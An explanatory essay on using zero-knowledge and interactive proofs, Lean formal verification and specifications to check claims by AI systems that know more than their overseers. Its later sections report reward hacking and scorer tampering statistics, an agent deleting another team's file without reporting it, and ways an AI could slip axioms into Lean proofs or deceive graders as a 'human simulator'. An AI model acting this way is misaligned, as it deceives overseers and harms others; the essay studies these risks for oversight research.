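# Zero-knowledge protocols as a template for checking claims by AI systems that know more than their overseers

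## How a zero-knowledge proof convinces without revealing

A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers devised these proofs in the 1980s for parties who distrust each other. For example, a customer can show a web server that she knows her password without sending it.

Some researchers who study AI oversight have turned to zero-knowledge proofs, and to the wider family of interactive proofs, because their problem looks similar. An AI system makes a claim that its overseers could not have established themselves, or could have established only with prohibitive effort. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company has broken. An expert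 could check the answer by reading all the pages, but that is a lot of work for one training label. The search for checks that take less work is called scalable oversight.

### Statement, witness and relation

In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim, and the verifier decides whether to accept it. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remark in *How to Avoid Debate* that if the prover is an AI model and the verifier is a human, the setup closely resembles what safe training requires. The human is then the overseer, a term that also covers a team or a trusted program that checks an AI system.

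The claim is a statement, x. The evidence for it is a witness, w, a piece of data that shows x to be true. A formal relation, R(x, w), fixed before any checking begins, defines which witnesses count as evidence for which statements.

A simple example, from Boaz Barak's lecture notes *An intensive introduction to cryptography* (2018), is the claim that some number has a factor ending in 7. Let the number be 8,633. Then x is the statement "8,633 has a factor ending in 7", the witness w is 97, and R(x, w) holds if w ends in 7 and divides 8,633 without remainder. Dividing 8,633 by 97 gives exactly 89, so the claim is true. The division is still quick for a number of six hundred digits, but no published method could factor a well-chosen number of that size in a reasonable time on today's computers. A weak verifier is useful only because checking a witness can be much easier than finding one.

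An obvious way to prove such a claim is to send the witness, but then the verifier has the factor too. Kolli and Anand (2026) make this point about several textbook proofs in *Verification in ML*, their notes on a lecture by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. In each proof, the verifier learns a factorisation, a square root or a route through a graph that it could in principle have done without.

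### Completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge

A proof that avoids this has to meet three conditions. The first is completeness, which means that an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier with high probability. The second is soundness, which means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. (Strictly, a proof is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, while an argument, as *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) defines it, need only be sound against provers that compute efficiently.) These guarantees are probabilistic because the verifier asks random questions, and a cheating prover may get lucky. More rounds of random questions can make that as unlikely as the verifier wants.

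The remaining condition, zero-knowledge, was harder to define because "the verifier learns nothing else" is not a mathematical definition. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985), which introduced zero-knowledge proofs, supplied one. The paper contrasts proofs that can be written down in a book with proofs that a lecturer explains in class, where listeners may interrupt, and asks how much knowledge a proof has to communicate. It answers by comparing what the listener hears with what the listener could have made up alone. Its example is a reporter deciding whether to telephone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter can produce at his typewriter the same conversations he would have had with the officer, with the same probabilities, he doesn't need to call.

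In the formal definition the typewriter becomes a simulator. This is an efficient algorithm that receives the statement x, gets neither the witness nor any help from the prover, and still produces a transcript like the one the verifier would have seen. For every efficient verifier V* there must be a simulator S such that, for every true statement x with witness w,

View of V* in its exchange with P(x, w) ≈ S(x)

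The left side is everything V* sees during its exchange with the prover P, namely the messages and its own coin tosses. The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can distinguish the two sides. If the verifier could have produced the whole exchange without the prover, it learned nothing from the exchange except that x is true.

The star on V* marks a verifier that may depart from the protocol. An example from Goldwasser and colleagues shows why the definition has to allow for that. The example uses remainders on division by a large number m, and only numbers that share no factor with m. A number counts as a square if it is the remainder of some perfect square. The prover claims that y is not a square. The verifier chooses a random r, tosses a coin to decide whether to send r² or y·r², and asks the prover which one it sent. If the claim is true, r² is always a square and y·r² never is, so a sufficiently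 powerful prover answers correctly every time. If the claim is false, both are random squares, and the prover can do no better than guess.

An honest verifier gains nothing from the replies, because it made the numbers and already knows the answers. But a dishonest one can send a number it made some other way and learn from the reply whether that number is a square. Goldwasser and colleagues fixed the protocol by having the prover check, before it answers, that the verifier made its number in one of the two permitted ways. The fixed version was their zero-knowledge proof that a number is not a square. They were surprised that one existed, because every earlier short proof of such a claim revealed the prime factors of m.

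### The three-colouring protocol

*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, which Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson first presented in 1986, showed that the idea reaches far beyond the special case of squares modulo m. Its protocol concerns colourings of graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. A three-colouring gives each vertex one of three colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2014), the cryptographer Matthew Green uses the example of mobile phone masts. The vertices are masts, an edge joins two masts whose signals overlap, and the colours are three frequency bands. A valid assignment can be very hard to find on a large network, so the owner might pay another firm to look for one. The firm does not want to hand over its solution before it is paid, but the owner does not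 want to pay before being sure that a solution exists.

Here the statement x is "this graph has a three-colouring", and the colouring itself is the witness. One round goes as follows.

1. The prover shuffles the names of the three colours at random. Everything that was red may become blue, everything blue may become green, and so on, which leaves the colouring as valid as before.
2. The prover writes each vertex's new colour on a slip, locks each slip in its own box, and gives the verifier all the boxes without the keys.
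3. The verifier picks one edge at random and names it.
4. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that edge. The verifier opens them, and if it does not find two different colours it rejects the claim on the spot.

The prover and verifier then start again with a new shuffle and new boxes. For a graph with m edges, Goldreich and colleagues prescribe m² rounds, and the verifier accepts if it finds no fault in any of them.

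Over a network, the prover needs a digital counterpart of the locked box. Cryptographers call it a commitment: it fixes a value now and reveals it later. A commitment has to be hiding, so that the verifier cannot read the value before the prover opens it, and binding, so that the prover cannot change the value after hearing the question. Bernstein and Gregory (2026), in *A quick look at zero-knowledge proofs*, build one in a few lines of code from a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string that is hard to work back from. Their first attempt, which they flag as wrong, hashes the bare colour names. Two green vertices then have identical hashes, and the verifier can read off the whole pattern of the colouring without opening a box. Their remedy is to hash each colour together with a random number, freshly drawn for each vertex. (They draw theirs from a range of a hundred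 to keep the example readable. In real use the range must be far too large for the verifier to try every value.)

A cheating prover can have a good chance of surviving a single round. Consider a graph with 10 edges, made of five vertices in a ring and a hub joined to each of them. It has no three-colouring, because the hub uses up one colour and the other two cannot alternate around a ring of odd length. A cheating prover does best with a colouring that has a single bad edge, meaning an edge whose two ends share a colour. The verifier picks that edge with probability 1/10, so the cheat survives the round with probability 0.9. No cheat can do better on any other graph with 10 edges, because if a graph has no three-colouring, every attempt to colour it with three colours leaves at least one bad edge.

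A cheating prover therefore survives a single round with probability 0.9 and still has about one chance in eight of surviving 20 rounds. After the full 100 rounds, the chance is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. An honest prover with a valid colouring passes every time. On larger graphs, the verifier is less likely to pick a single bad edge in any one round, so the number of rounds has to grow with the number of edges. Ten rounds per edge always keep the cheat's chance below 0.00005. The m² rule uses more rounds than that on these larger graphs, and the cheat's chance shrinks as the graph grows.

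The shuffle matters because the verifier sees many rounds. If the prover kept the same colours throughout, the verifier could record two each round and soon have the entire solution. With a fresh shuffle each round, the two colours it sees are equally likely to be any of the six ordered pairs of different colours, regardless of what it saw in earlier rounds.

### Faking the transcript

To show that this protocol leaks nothing, we need a simulator, which can be a simple program that has no colouring. At the start of each round, the simulator picks an edge at random, puts two different random colours in the boxes at its ends, and fills all the other boxes with dummies. It then runs the verifier's program to see which edge it selects. If the program selects the same edge, the simulator opens the two boxes and adds the round to its transcript. Otherwise, it discards the attempt, restores the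 program to its state at the start of the round, and tries again.

On a graph with 10 edges, about one attempt in ten succeeds, so a transcript of 100 rounds takes about 1,000 attempts, which a computer can make quickly. A dishonest verifier cannot prevent this by choosing its edge based on the boxes it receives, because the boxes look the same to it wherever the dummies are. The finished transcript differs from a real one only in the boxes that nobody opens, and the hiding property of commitments ensures that no efficient test can detect that difference.

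The verifier has reason to believe a real prover even though a simulator with no colouring can produce a perfect transcript. Green's second instalment, *Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2017), explains that the simulator can rewind the verifier, which no real prover can do. A real prover has to lock its boxes before it hears the question and cannot change them afterwards. The verifier is convinced because it chose the edges itself, unpredictably, after the prover had committed. The transcript alone is worthless as evidence, because the simulator could produce an equally convincing one for the hub and ring, which have no three-colouring. A verifier who took part therefore cannot use the transcript to persuade anybody else.

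### Every claim with a checkable witness

The result is important because a great many other claims can be translated into claims about coloured graphs. NP is the class of claims that have a short witness which a verifier can check efficiently, meaning that the witness's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the statement x. The claim about factors and three-colouring both belong to NP. Three-colouring is also NP-complete, which means that a mechanical recipe can turn any statement x in NP into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when x is true.

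The recipe exists because checking R(x, w) is a computation, which can be broken into many small logical steps. One can write a logical formula that is satisfied only if every step is correct, then build a graph for which any valid colouring gives a way to satisfy the formula. To prove in zero knowledge that a number has a factor ending in 7, the prover and verifier each construct the corresponding graph, so the verifier need not trust the prover to supply the right one. The prover then converts the factor into a colouring, and they run the protocol above. Goldreich and colleagues used this method to prove that every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption exists. One-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, are enough to build the commitments.

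*How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1987) applies this result to mathematics. If someone has a proof of a theorem in a standard logical system and is willing to state an upper limit on its length, then "this theorem has a proof no longer than that" is a claim in NP, with the proof as its witness. The discoverer can therefore convince colleagues that the proof exists while keeping every line of it secret. Blum also found a protocol for three-colouring that needs fewer rounds. In each round, the verifier asks to see either that the boxes describe the right graph or that the colouring inside them is valid, and a cheating prover can prepare for only one of the two requests. The chance that the cheating goes undetected halves with each round, so 15 rounds bring it down to the 0.00003 that took 100 rounds before. It would still be impractical to translate a large real-world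 claim into a graph and run these protocols on it. Green calls the idea insanely silly as engineering, and the proof systems now in use work by other means.

### Two things in one protocol

The three-colouring protocol uses different steps to convince the verifier and to hide the prover's colouring. Without the shuffle, it would still catch cheats but would leak the colouring. The protocol convinces the verifier because the prover must fill the boxes before learning which edge will be checked. If the prover knew the edge first, any cheat could put different colours at its two ends, as the simulator does, and the protocol would prove nothing, though it would still hide everything.

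People who check AI systems do not always want a proof that both convinces them and hides the evidence. In Guan and colleagues' example, the overseer is allowed to read the company's records but lacks the time, so it needs only to be convinced. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes an employer who has to know whether an AI system's verdict that an employee is fit to work at heights is correct, but who should never see the employee's medical records. The published verdict is the statement x, and the medical records are the witness w.

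## The argument from a secret witness to an AI that knows more

The owner of the phone masts never finds a colouring herself, but by the end of the protocol she has excellent grounds for believing that one exists. The hope of overseeing AI systems in the same way rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The AI system knows things that its overseer does not know.
2. What it knows can serve as a witness for the claims that the overseer needs to check.
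3. The overseer can check a witness that it could not have found.
4. A protocol can make false claims fail with high probability, however the system behaves.

If all four hold, an overseer needs to know only enough to run the check, even if the system it oversees knows more.

Premises 3 and 4 are safe to accept when there is a fixed relation R(x, w) that a computer can evaluate quickly. The claims then belong to NP, and a false claim has no witness for the prover to send. (Nobody has proved that some witnesses are hard to find, but most of cryptography assumes it.) Premise 1 can hold simply because a language model has read company records that its overseer skipped. Premise 2 is much less certain, and the conclusion fails without it.

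Researchers have taken up the argument in several forms, most of which leave out secrecy. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a protocol called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, recall the analogy behind it. If an AI system says that a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true and false for its variables, it can supply that choice for a human to check. In theory, letting two systems answer each other over many rounds extends the method to a far larger class of problems called PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes.

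Goldwasser's lecture, as Kolli and Anand record it, presents the proof systems of the 1980s and early 1990s as a natural starting point for checking AI models. Its list includes zero-knowledge proofs, debates and proofs with several provers. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compares seven protocols in which neural networks play the prover and the verifier. Only two are zero-knowledge, both new in that paper, which suggests using secrecy to stop people from copying a model by questioning it. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız are unusual in wanting to hide the evidence from the overseer. In their example, the overseer is an employer who must not see the medical records.

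### Ways of knowing more

Whether premise 2 holds depends on what the system has that the overseer lacks. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, mention three possibilities: the system may have observed more, learned a better model of the world from the same observations, or have more computing power to reason with. For oversight, the list should also include better judgement and access to the system's own internal state.

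The easy case is a short piece of data, such as 97, a factor of 8,633. Someone who has it can write it down, and the overseer can check it whether the holder found it by trial, bought it or guessed it.

Extra observations come close to this when other people can repeat them. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified it in the sky. In 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the calculated position and found the planet about one degree away. The position was a short piece of data that could be checked with a telescope. An old sensor log that only the AI system has seen is weaker evidence, because the overseer must also rule out that the system invented it.

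More computing power does not by itself give the prover a witness. Kolli and Anand give the example of two graphs where no relabelling of the vertices turns one into the other. A powerful prover could check this by trying every relabelling, but for graphs with 20 vertices there are more than two billion billion. That list is too long to send, and nobody knows of a short witness that would always work instead. Interaction solves this problem, as it did for numbers that are not squares. The verifier secretly chooses one of the graphs, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which graph it chose. The prover could not reliably answer correctly if the claim were false, so its answers can convince the verifier without a witness. Premise 2 can therefore be relaxed for claims like these, as long as they have an exact mathematical definition.

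Learning is harder to deal with. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that navigates with a camera and a laser scanner. A human overseer receives both feeds, but she can't interpret the scanner's cloud of points, while the drone has learned to read shapes and distances from it. The drone's advantage is in its network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. The overseer could have a copy of those too, but she would still have no rule for deciding whether they give the right distances.

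The same difficulty arises when one person has better judgement than another. Suppose an experienced doctor examines a feverish child and diagnoses meningitis rather than flu, and a student has to decide whether to believe her. She can point to signs such as the stiff neck and the way the child turned from the light. The student can confirm each sign, but the signs do not settle the diagnosis, because they also occur in other illnesses. The doctor is also relying on a sense, formed over thousands of patients, of how much each sign should count in a child like this one. She cannot write those weights down, and even if she could, the student would have no way to tell whether they were right.

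A laboratory test of the child's spinal fluid could decide the question. The laboratory would then do the checking, and the doctor's experience would have helped the student only to choose the test. That help is still valuable, and an AI system with good judgement might often provide it by suggesting a test its overseer would not have thought of. But this works only where such a test exists.

### What it means for a prover to know something

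An AI system's internal state falls short as evidence, although it looks more promising because it is data and the overseer can often copy it. The way cryptographers define knowledge helps explain why. They needed a definition because it can be worth proving knowledge about a statement that is obviously true. The standard example is a protocol that Claus Schnorr presented in 1989.

When divided by 23, the powers of 2 leave remainders 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1 and then repeat, so there are 11 different remainders. Let x be 13. The witness w is the exponent that produces it, which is 7, and R(x, w) holds if 2ʷ leaves remainder x. Anyone can see that 13 is on the list, so there is no point in proving that it has an exponent. But when the numbers are well chosen and hundreds of digits long, no published method finds the exponent in a reasonable time on today's computers. Someone who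 knows the exponent can use it like a password, and she needs to prove that she knows it.

One run of the protocol goes like this:

1. The prover picks a random number r from 0 to 10, here 4, and sends 2⁴, which is 16.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge c from 0 to 10, here 3.
3. The prover answers with s = r + c·w, keeping only the remainder on division by 11. That is 4 + 21 = 25, which leaves 3.
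4. The verifier checks that 2ˢ and 16·13ᶜ leave the same remainder on division by 23. Here both leave 8, so it accepts.

The answer 3 reveals nothing about w, because the random r masks it. Now imagine an observer who can save the prover's state just after it has sent 16. The observer asks challenge 3 and gets the answer 3, then restores the saved state, asks challenge 5 and gets 4 + 35 = 39, which leaves 6. The same r went into both answers, so it drops out when the observer subtracts one from the other:

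w = (3 − 6) / (3 − 5) = 3/2 = 7 (mod 11)

(Dividing by 2 here means multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11. So 3 divided by 2 is 3 × 6 = 18, which leaves remainder 7.) The observer has recovered the secret from two answers. Cryptographers call such an observer an extractor, and say that a prover knows a witness if an extractor can recover the witness from it.

The formal definition that Kolli and Anand give covers cheating provers as well. Take any prover that convinces the verifier with some non-negligible probability ε. There must be an extractor that can run this prover repeatedly from the same starting point, ask it different questions, and output w in an expected time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and of 1/ε. The 1/ε is there because a prover that rarely succeeds takes more attempts to extract from. The real verifier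 cannot do any of this, since it gets one answer to each first message and the prover draws a new r every time. (An overseer who runs an AI model on its own machines can restart it from a saved state, so the idea is less far-fetched for AI than for people.)

A prover without the exponent can still pass by luck. If it guesses that the challenge will be 3, it can choose an answer in advance, say 3, and work backwards to a first message that fits, which is 16 again. It passes if the guess is right, which happens one time in eleven. In real use there are so many possible challenges that such guesses practically never succeed. A prover that passes reliably must be able to answer at least two challenges to the same first message, and any prover that can do that contains the secret in a form that someone could extract.

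This account of knowledge depends on the relation, since the extractor's output counts as the secret because 2⁷ leaves remainder 13, which anyone can confirm. The account involves no psychology, and how the prover stores the secret doesn't matter.

### Knowledge without a relation

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the corresponding problem for what an AI system knows about the world. Its example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. An AI system plans what the machinery should do. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show if the machinery carries out a given plan, and human overseers approve plans whose forecast video ends with the diamond on its pedestal. In some of these videos, the diamond appears to be there only because someone has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the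 camera. To forecast such a video correctly, the predictor must have taken the swap or the tampering into account. The overseers would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious method is to add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. The developers train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. One is a direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. The other is a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. Nothing in the training data favours the translator, and mistakes in the labels would favour the simulator, because it reproduces them. The two disagree only about thefts that no viewer could detect, which are the cases the overseer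 cares about.

In an easy case, one can simply specify the translation. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, and a person thinks in terms of "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack", a short program can look up where the diamond's coordinates fall. In general, though, Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no precise way to say what the translation should do or why one should exist. They also have no formal definition of the predictor's knowledge, and leave that to human judgement until someone solves the problem. The statement x can be "the diamond is gone" and w can be the predictor's whole internal state, but nobody can write down the relation R(x, w).

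The extractor recovers the exponent from the prover's messages alone. The SmartVault's overseer, by contrast, may have a copy of every number inside the predictor and still be unable to tell which interpretation of those numbers is correct. More access would not help, because the overseer has no way to recognise the right answer. Cryptographers design proofs of knowledge to exclude any prover that passes the checks without the secret. The human simulator is much like such a prover, because it satisfies the people who grade it without using what the predictor has computed about the diamond.

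Christiano and colleagues also consider a version in which the hidden knowledge is short. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool a human observer, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, but could follow the trick if the operator explained it. The operator's secret is therefore close to a witness. Training on such cases penalises a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates a more thorough observer who goes through all hundred flaws, because a human observer could in principle find any secret a human operator can have. That reporter would still miss tampering that works in ways no person understands.

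Friedl and colleagues proved a formal version of this worry. They define an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the system's own model of the world. Suppose the evaluator who grades the answers makes no mistakes during training but would make some in situations outside it. Then a training method that depends only on behaviour, and does not distinguish between systems that perform optimally in training, may produce a system that predicts the evaluator's verdicts instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally in training is dishonest in this way. The proof assumes that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables, so the problem arises even when it is easy to translate between their descriptions.

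The theorem shows that behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system when the evaluator is perfect in training, though such a system remains possible. It also leaves room for methods that look inside the model, which have had some success. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the right answer despite the wrong output. This is good evidence that a model can represent the truth internally while its output is false. But the experimenters could tell a good classifier from a bad one because they had the right answers, which the SmartVault's overseer lacks for the thefts that matter.

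### An advantage that comes from learning

Lechner and colleagues object that the theory of debate credits AI systems with the wrong advantage. Early work assumed that the AI could solve any problem in PSPACE, and the human only problems that a computer can solve efficiently. But an AI system is a computer. If a quantum computer can efficiently simulate every machine that physics allows, as many theorists believe, then no AI system is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP. Lechner and colleagues argue that a system that appears to solve them has probably learned something about the cases that nature produces. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. On this view, an AI's advantage is more like the doctor's than like that of someone who knows a number's factors.

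Their objection also concerns training. The theory shows that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but not that training will find it. In one of their examples, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. The proposer names an answer and picks one of two arguments for it. The decisive argument leads the judge to the truth whatever the opponent replies. With the other, the judge adopts whichever answer the opponent's reply supports. The proposer does not know which answer is true or which argument is decisive, so it has four combinations to try, and it sensibly keeps each one until that combination loses.

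If the opponent always contradicts the proposed answer, the proposer gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average before it settles on the correct one. If the developers instead require only that the opponent minimise the number of rounds it loses in the worst case, every strategy counts as optimal, including always conceding, because every strategy loses every round in the worst case. With probability 1/4, the proposer begins with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. If the opponent always concedes, the judge then agrees and the proposer never has a reason to change. On average, at least a quarter of all answers are therefore wrong, even though the judge follows the rules.

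Lechner and colleagues fix this example by penalising the opponent only for rounds it could have won. This fix is not enough in another of their examples, where opponents trained this way can leave the proposer wrong in half the rounds, while two debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. Wrong verdicts from the judge can add many more mistakes. For some problems on which an ideal learner with a perfect judge would make d mistakes, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess, the number of extra mistakes is closer to k.

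These difficulties are serious for debate as a training method but less damaging to the argument from a witness, because checking an answer does not depend on how the prover found it. Lechner and colleagues distinguish teaching a system to compute something from checking that it has done so. A satisfying assignment of variables passes the same test whether the system found it by exhaustive search or by learned intuition. Soundness is no weaker if the real prover is less powerful than the theory allowed for. Completeness requires only that the system can produce evidence for the claims it makes. Some later theory also drops the assumption of an implausibly strong prover. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a form of debate, due to Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which the provers run efficiently.

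We can test this reply with AlphaFold. In the NP-hard mathematical versions of protein folding, the task is to find a fold whose energy is below some limit. A proposed fold is its own witness because anyone can compute its energy, even if a neural network guessed the fold. But the biologist wants to know whether the protein takes that shape in a living cell. Computing the energy cannot answer that, so she has to run laboratory experiments.

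Poor training also does less harm when there is one prover and a witness. A badly trained prover fails to produce the witness, so the overseer rejects a claim that may well be true. Kolli and Anand point out that a rejection means only that the verifier was not convinced. The overseer loses a useful answer but does not accept a false one. In debate, soundness depends on an opponent who has learned to object, so the overseer can accept a false answer, as the case of the conceding opponent shows.

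The objection still applies where a system's learned knowledge provides no witness for the individual answer. Cryptographers have a partial remedy called PAC verification, which Hammond and Adam-Day list among related work. The prover hands over a whole learned rule, and the verifier checks that it is close to the best available. The check is only worthwhile if it takes fewer resources than learning the rule afresh, for instance fewer examples. The student in the hospital could use something similar if he had enough past cases with known outcomes. He would learn how often the doctor is right about meningitis, but would still have to decide whether to believe her about this child.

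## Which claims come with a formal relation

A proof system needs a formal relation R(x, w), fixed before the check begins, that defines what would prove a claim and leaves no room for discretion. The student at the hospital has no such relation to consult, because nobody has written down what would prove the doctor right. If the parties defined the relation later, the prover could argue for whichever version fit its evidence.

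The verifier must also be able to apply the definition. The claim that a program never crashes is exact, but Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no procedure can decide it for every program. So the verifier needs a verification predicate, a procedure it can run to decide whether the relation holds. For the factor of 8,633, this procedure was a single division.

### Proofs in Lean

Mathematics has the best supply of relations that a computer can check. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column (2026), Konstantin Kakaes explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes them as 2j and 2k, gives j + k as the number whose double is their sum, and cites the rule that 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). A small program, the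 kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already accepted. The statement x is the theorem in Lean's notation, the witness w is the formal proof, and R(x, w) holds if the kernel accepts w as a proof of x.

AI systems can now supply such witnesses for very hard theorems. In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge conjectured that waves can focus extremely only for brief periods, so that focusing is much milder at a typical moment than at the worst one. An OpenAI model found a proof of this local smoothing conjecture for every dimension on 18 October 2026, and a version in Lean was ready the next day. OpenAI announced the result a week later in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which describes the company's manuscripts as raw research data that experts still have to turn into understanding. An overseer who only wants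 to know whether the theorem is true can check the Lean proof without waiting for those experts.

OpenAI published both the written proof and the Lean code, so this check involved no secrecy, and anyone with a suitable computer can run the kernel again. The check uses no random questions, so a cheat can't get through by luck, and the file that convinces one reader will convince the next. OpenAI has sometimes withheld how its models found their results. As of 6 October, it had released papers on 372 open problems, but according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), it had published the prompts, which the kernel does not need, for only ten of them.

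The kernel needs a formal statement, and somebody has to make sure that it is the right one. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A mathematician who asks for two different numbers whose difference is zero expects that there are none, but 3 and 5 satisfy the formal version. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 problems (Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third). Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

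A person can check the formal statement and leave the proof to a computer, so the person's job can be small even when the proof is enormous. One of the October papers takes 199 pages to show that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a certain region. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for a trick. In September, Anthropic's agents produced about 13 million lines of code to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement fits on one line.

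An overseer still has to remember which claim the computer checked. In December 2026, OpenAI published six papers on four-dimensional spaces that match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains, Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth Poincaré conjecture. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many, but Lean did not check that claim.

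An AI system that wanted to mislead its overseer could also add the theorem to the list of axioms, which would reduce the proof to one step, or tamper with the way Lean displays the statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same class as deliberate attacks. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person first write the theorem statement in an environment the AI cannot touch. A tool called comparator then builds the AI's proof in isolation and checks it again outside. According to Reservoir, Lean's index of software packages, a successful check guarantees that the proof is of the same statement the person wrote, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

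This is almost exactly what a formal relation requires, including fixing x before the prover answers. The Lean Language Reference also lists what the user still has to trust. Lean's logic must be consistent, the isolation must hold, the tool must work, and no bug may affect every checker at once. The user must also have written the statement correctly. More software can reduce the other risks, but only the user can check that the statement says what she meant.

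### Programs and their specifications

The same method works for computer programs. The relation comes from a specification, which is an exact description of what a program must do, and the witness is a formal proof that the program does it on every input. Such a proof is much stronger than testing, which covers only the inputs someone tries.

Suppose a hospital manager wants a program that removes duplicate entries from the patient list, and she specifies that no patient may appear twice in the output. A program that outputs an empty list satisfies this specification. If she adds that every patient in the input must appear in the output, the program can still keep the entry with a patient's 2019 address and delete the one with the 2026 address. She wanted the newest entry but did not think to write that down. In both cases, a proof that the program meets the specification would be valid,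 and a checker with perfect soundness would be right to accept it. The difference between what a specification requires and what its author wanted is called the specification gap.

Von Hippel, who co-founded a company that translates informal claims into formal ones, argues in *Proofs, Not Prayers* for overseeing AI systems in this way. He would ask an AI system that writes an application to also prove that the application is reliable and has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviours, and a theorem prover would check the proof. The overseer would then not need to understand the code or trust the system that wrote it. He admits that this helps only with what can be proved or disproved, so it will not stop a model from teaching somebody to make a chemical weapon.

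The trouble with this proposal is that no specification can rule out "unintended" behaviour in general, because it would have to state what people intend. An AI system could write the specification too, but the overseer would then have to read it to check that it matches her intentions. She still gains something if the specification is much shorter than the program. In mathematics the saving is huge, because mathematicians have spent centuries agreeing on definitions. Some software comes close, such as an encryption routine that must follow a published standard. The hospital's patient list does not, and neither do most tasks that people give to AI agents. Some specifications refer to a person's judgment, as in "a security expert would approve this code", and nobody can run that check without that expert.

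(Other claims about computation have exact relations too. Google's proof that it holds a certain quantum circuit rests on one, as do proofs that a particular AI model produced a particular output.)

Often the relation is just a set of tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. This is common. In experiments with six frontier models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work.

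In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Averaged over 25 scenarios, agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs.

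These figures cover more than the specification gap. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should not cross. Only the second is the specification gap itself. Tampering with the scorer attacks the checking procedure, and crossing a boundary may break a rule that somebody did write down. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It met the instruction by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done. A rule that agents may delete only their own team's files would have prevented this, and software could easily enforce it, but somebody has to think of the rule.

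The figures also measure only how often agents cheat, so they don't show how often agents could. A rate of 0.8% is good news for anyone who uses the model, but a flaw in the specification is still there even if the present agent rarely exploits it.

### A warhead and its reference

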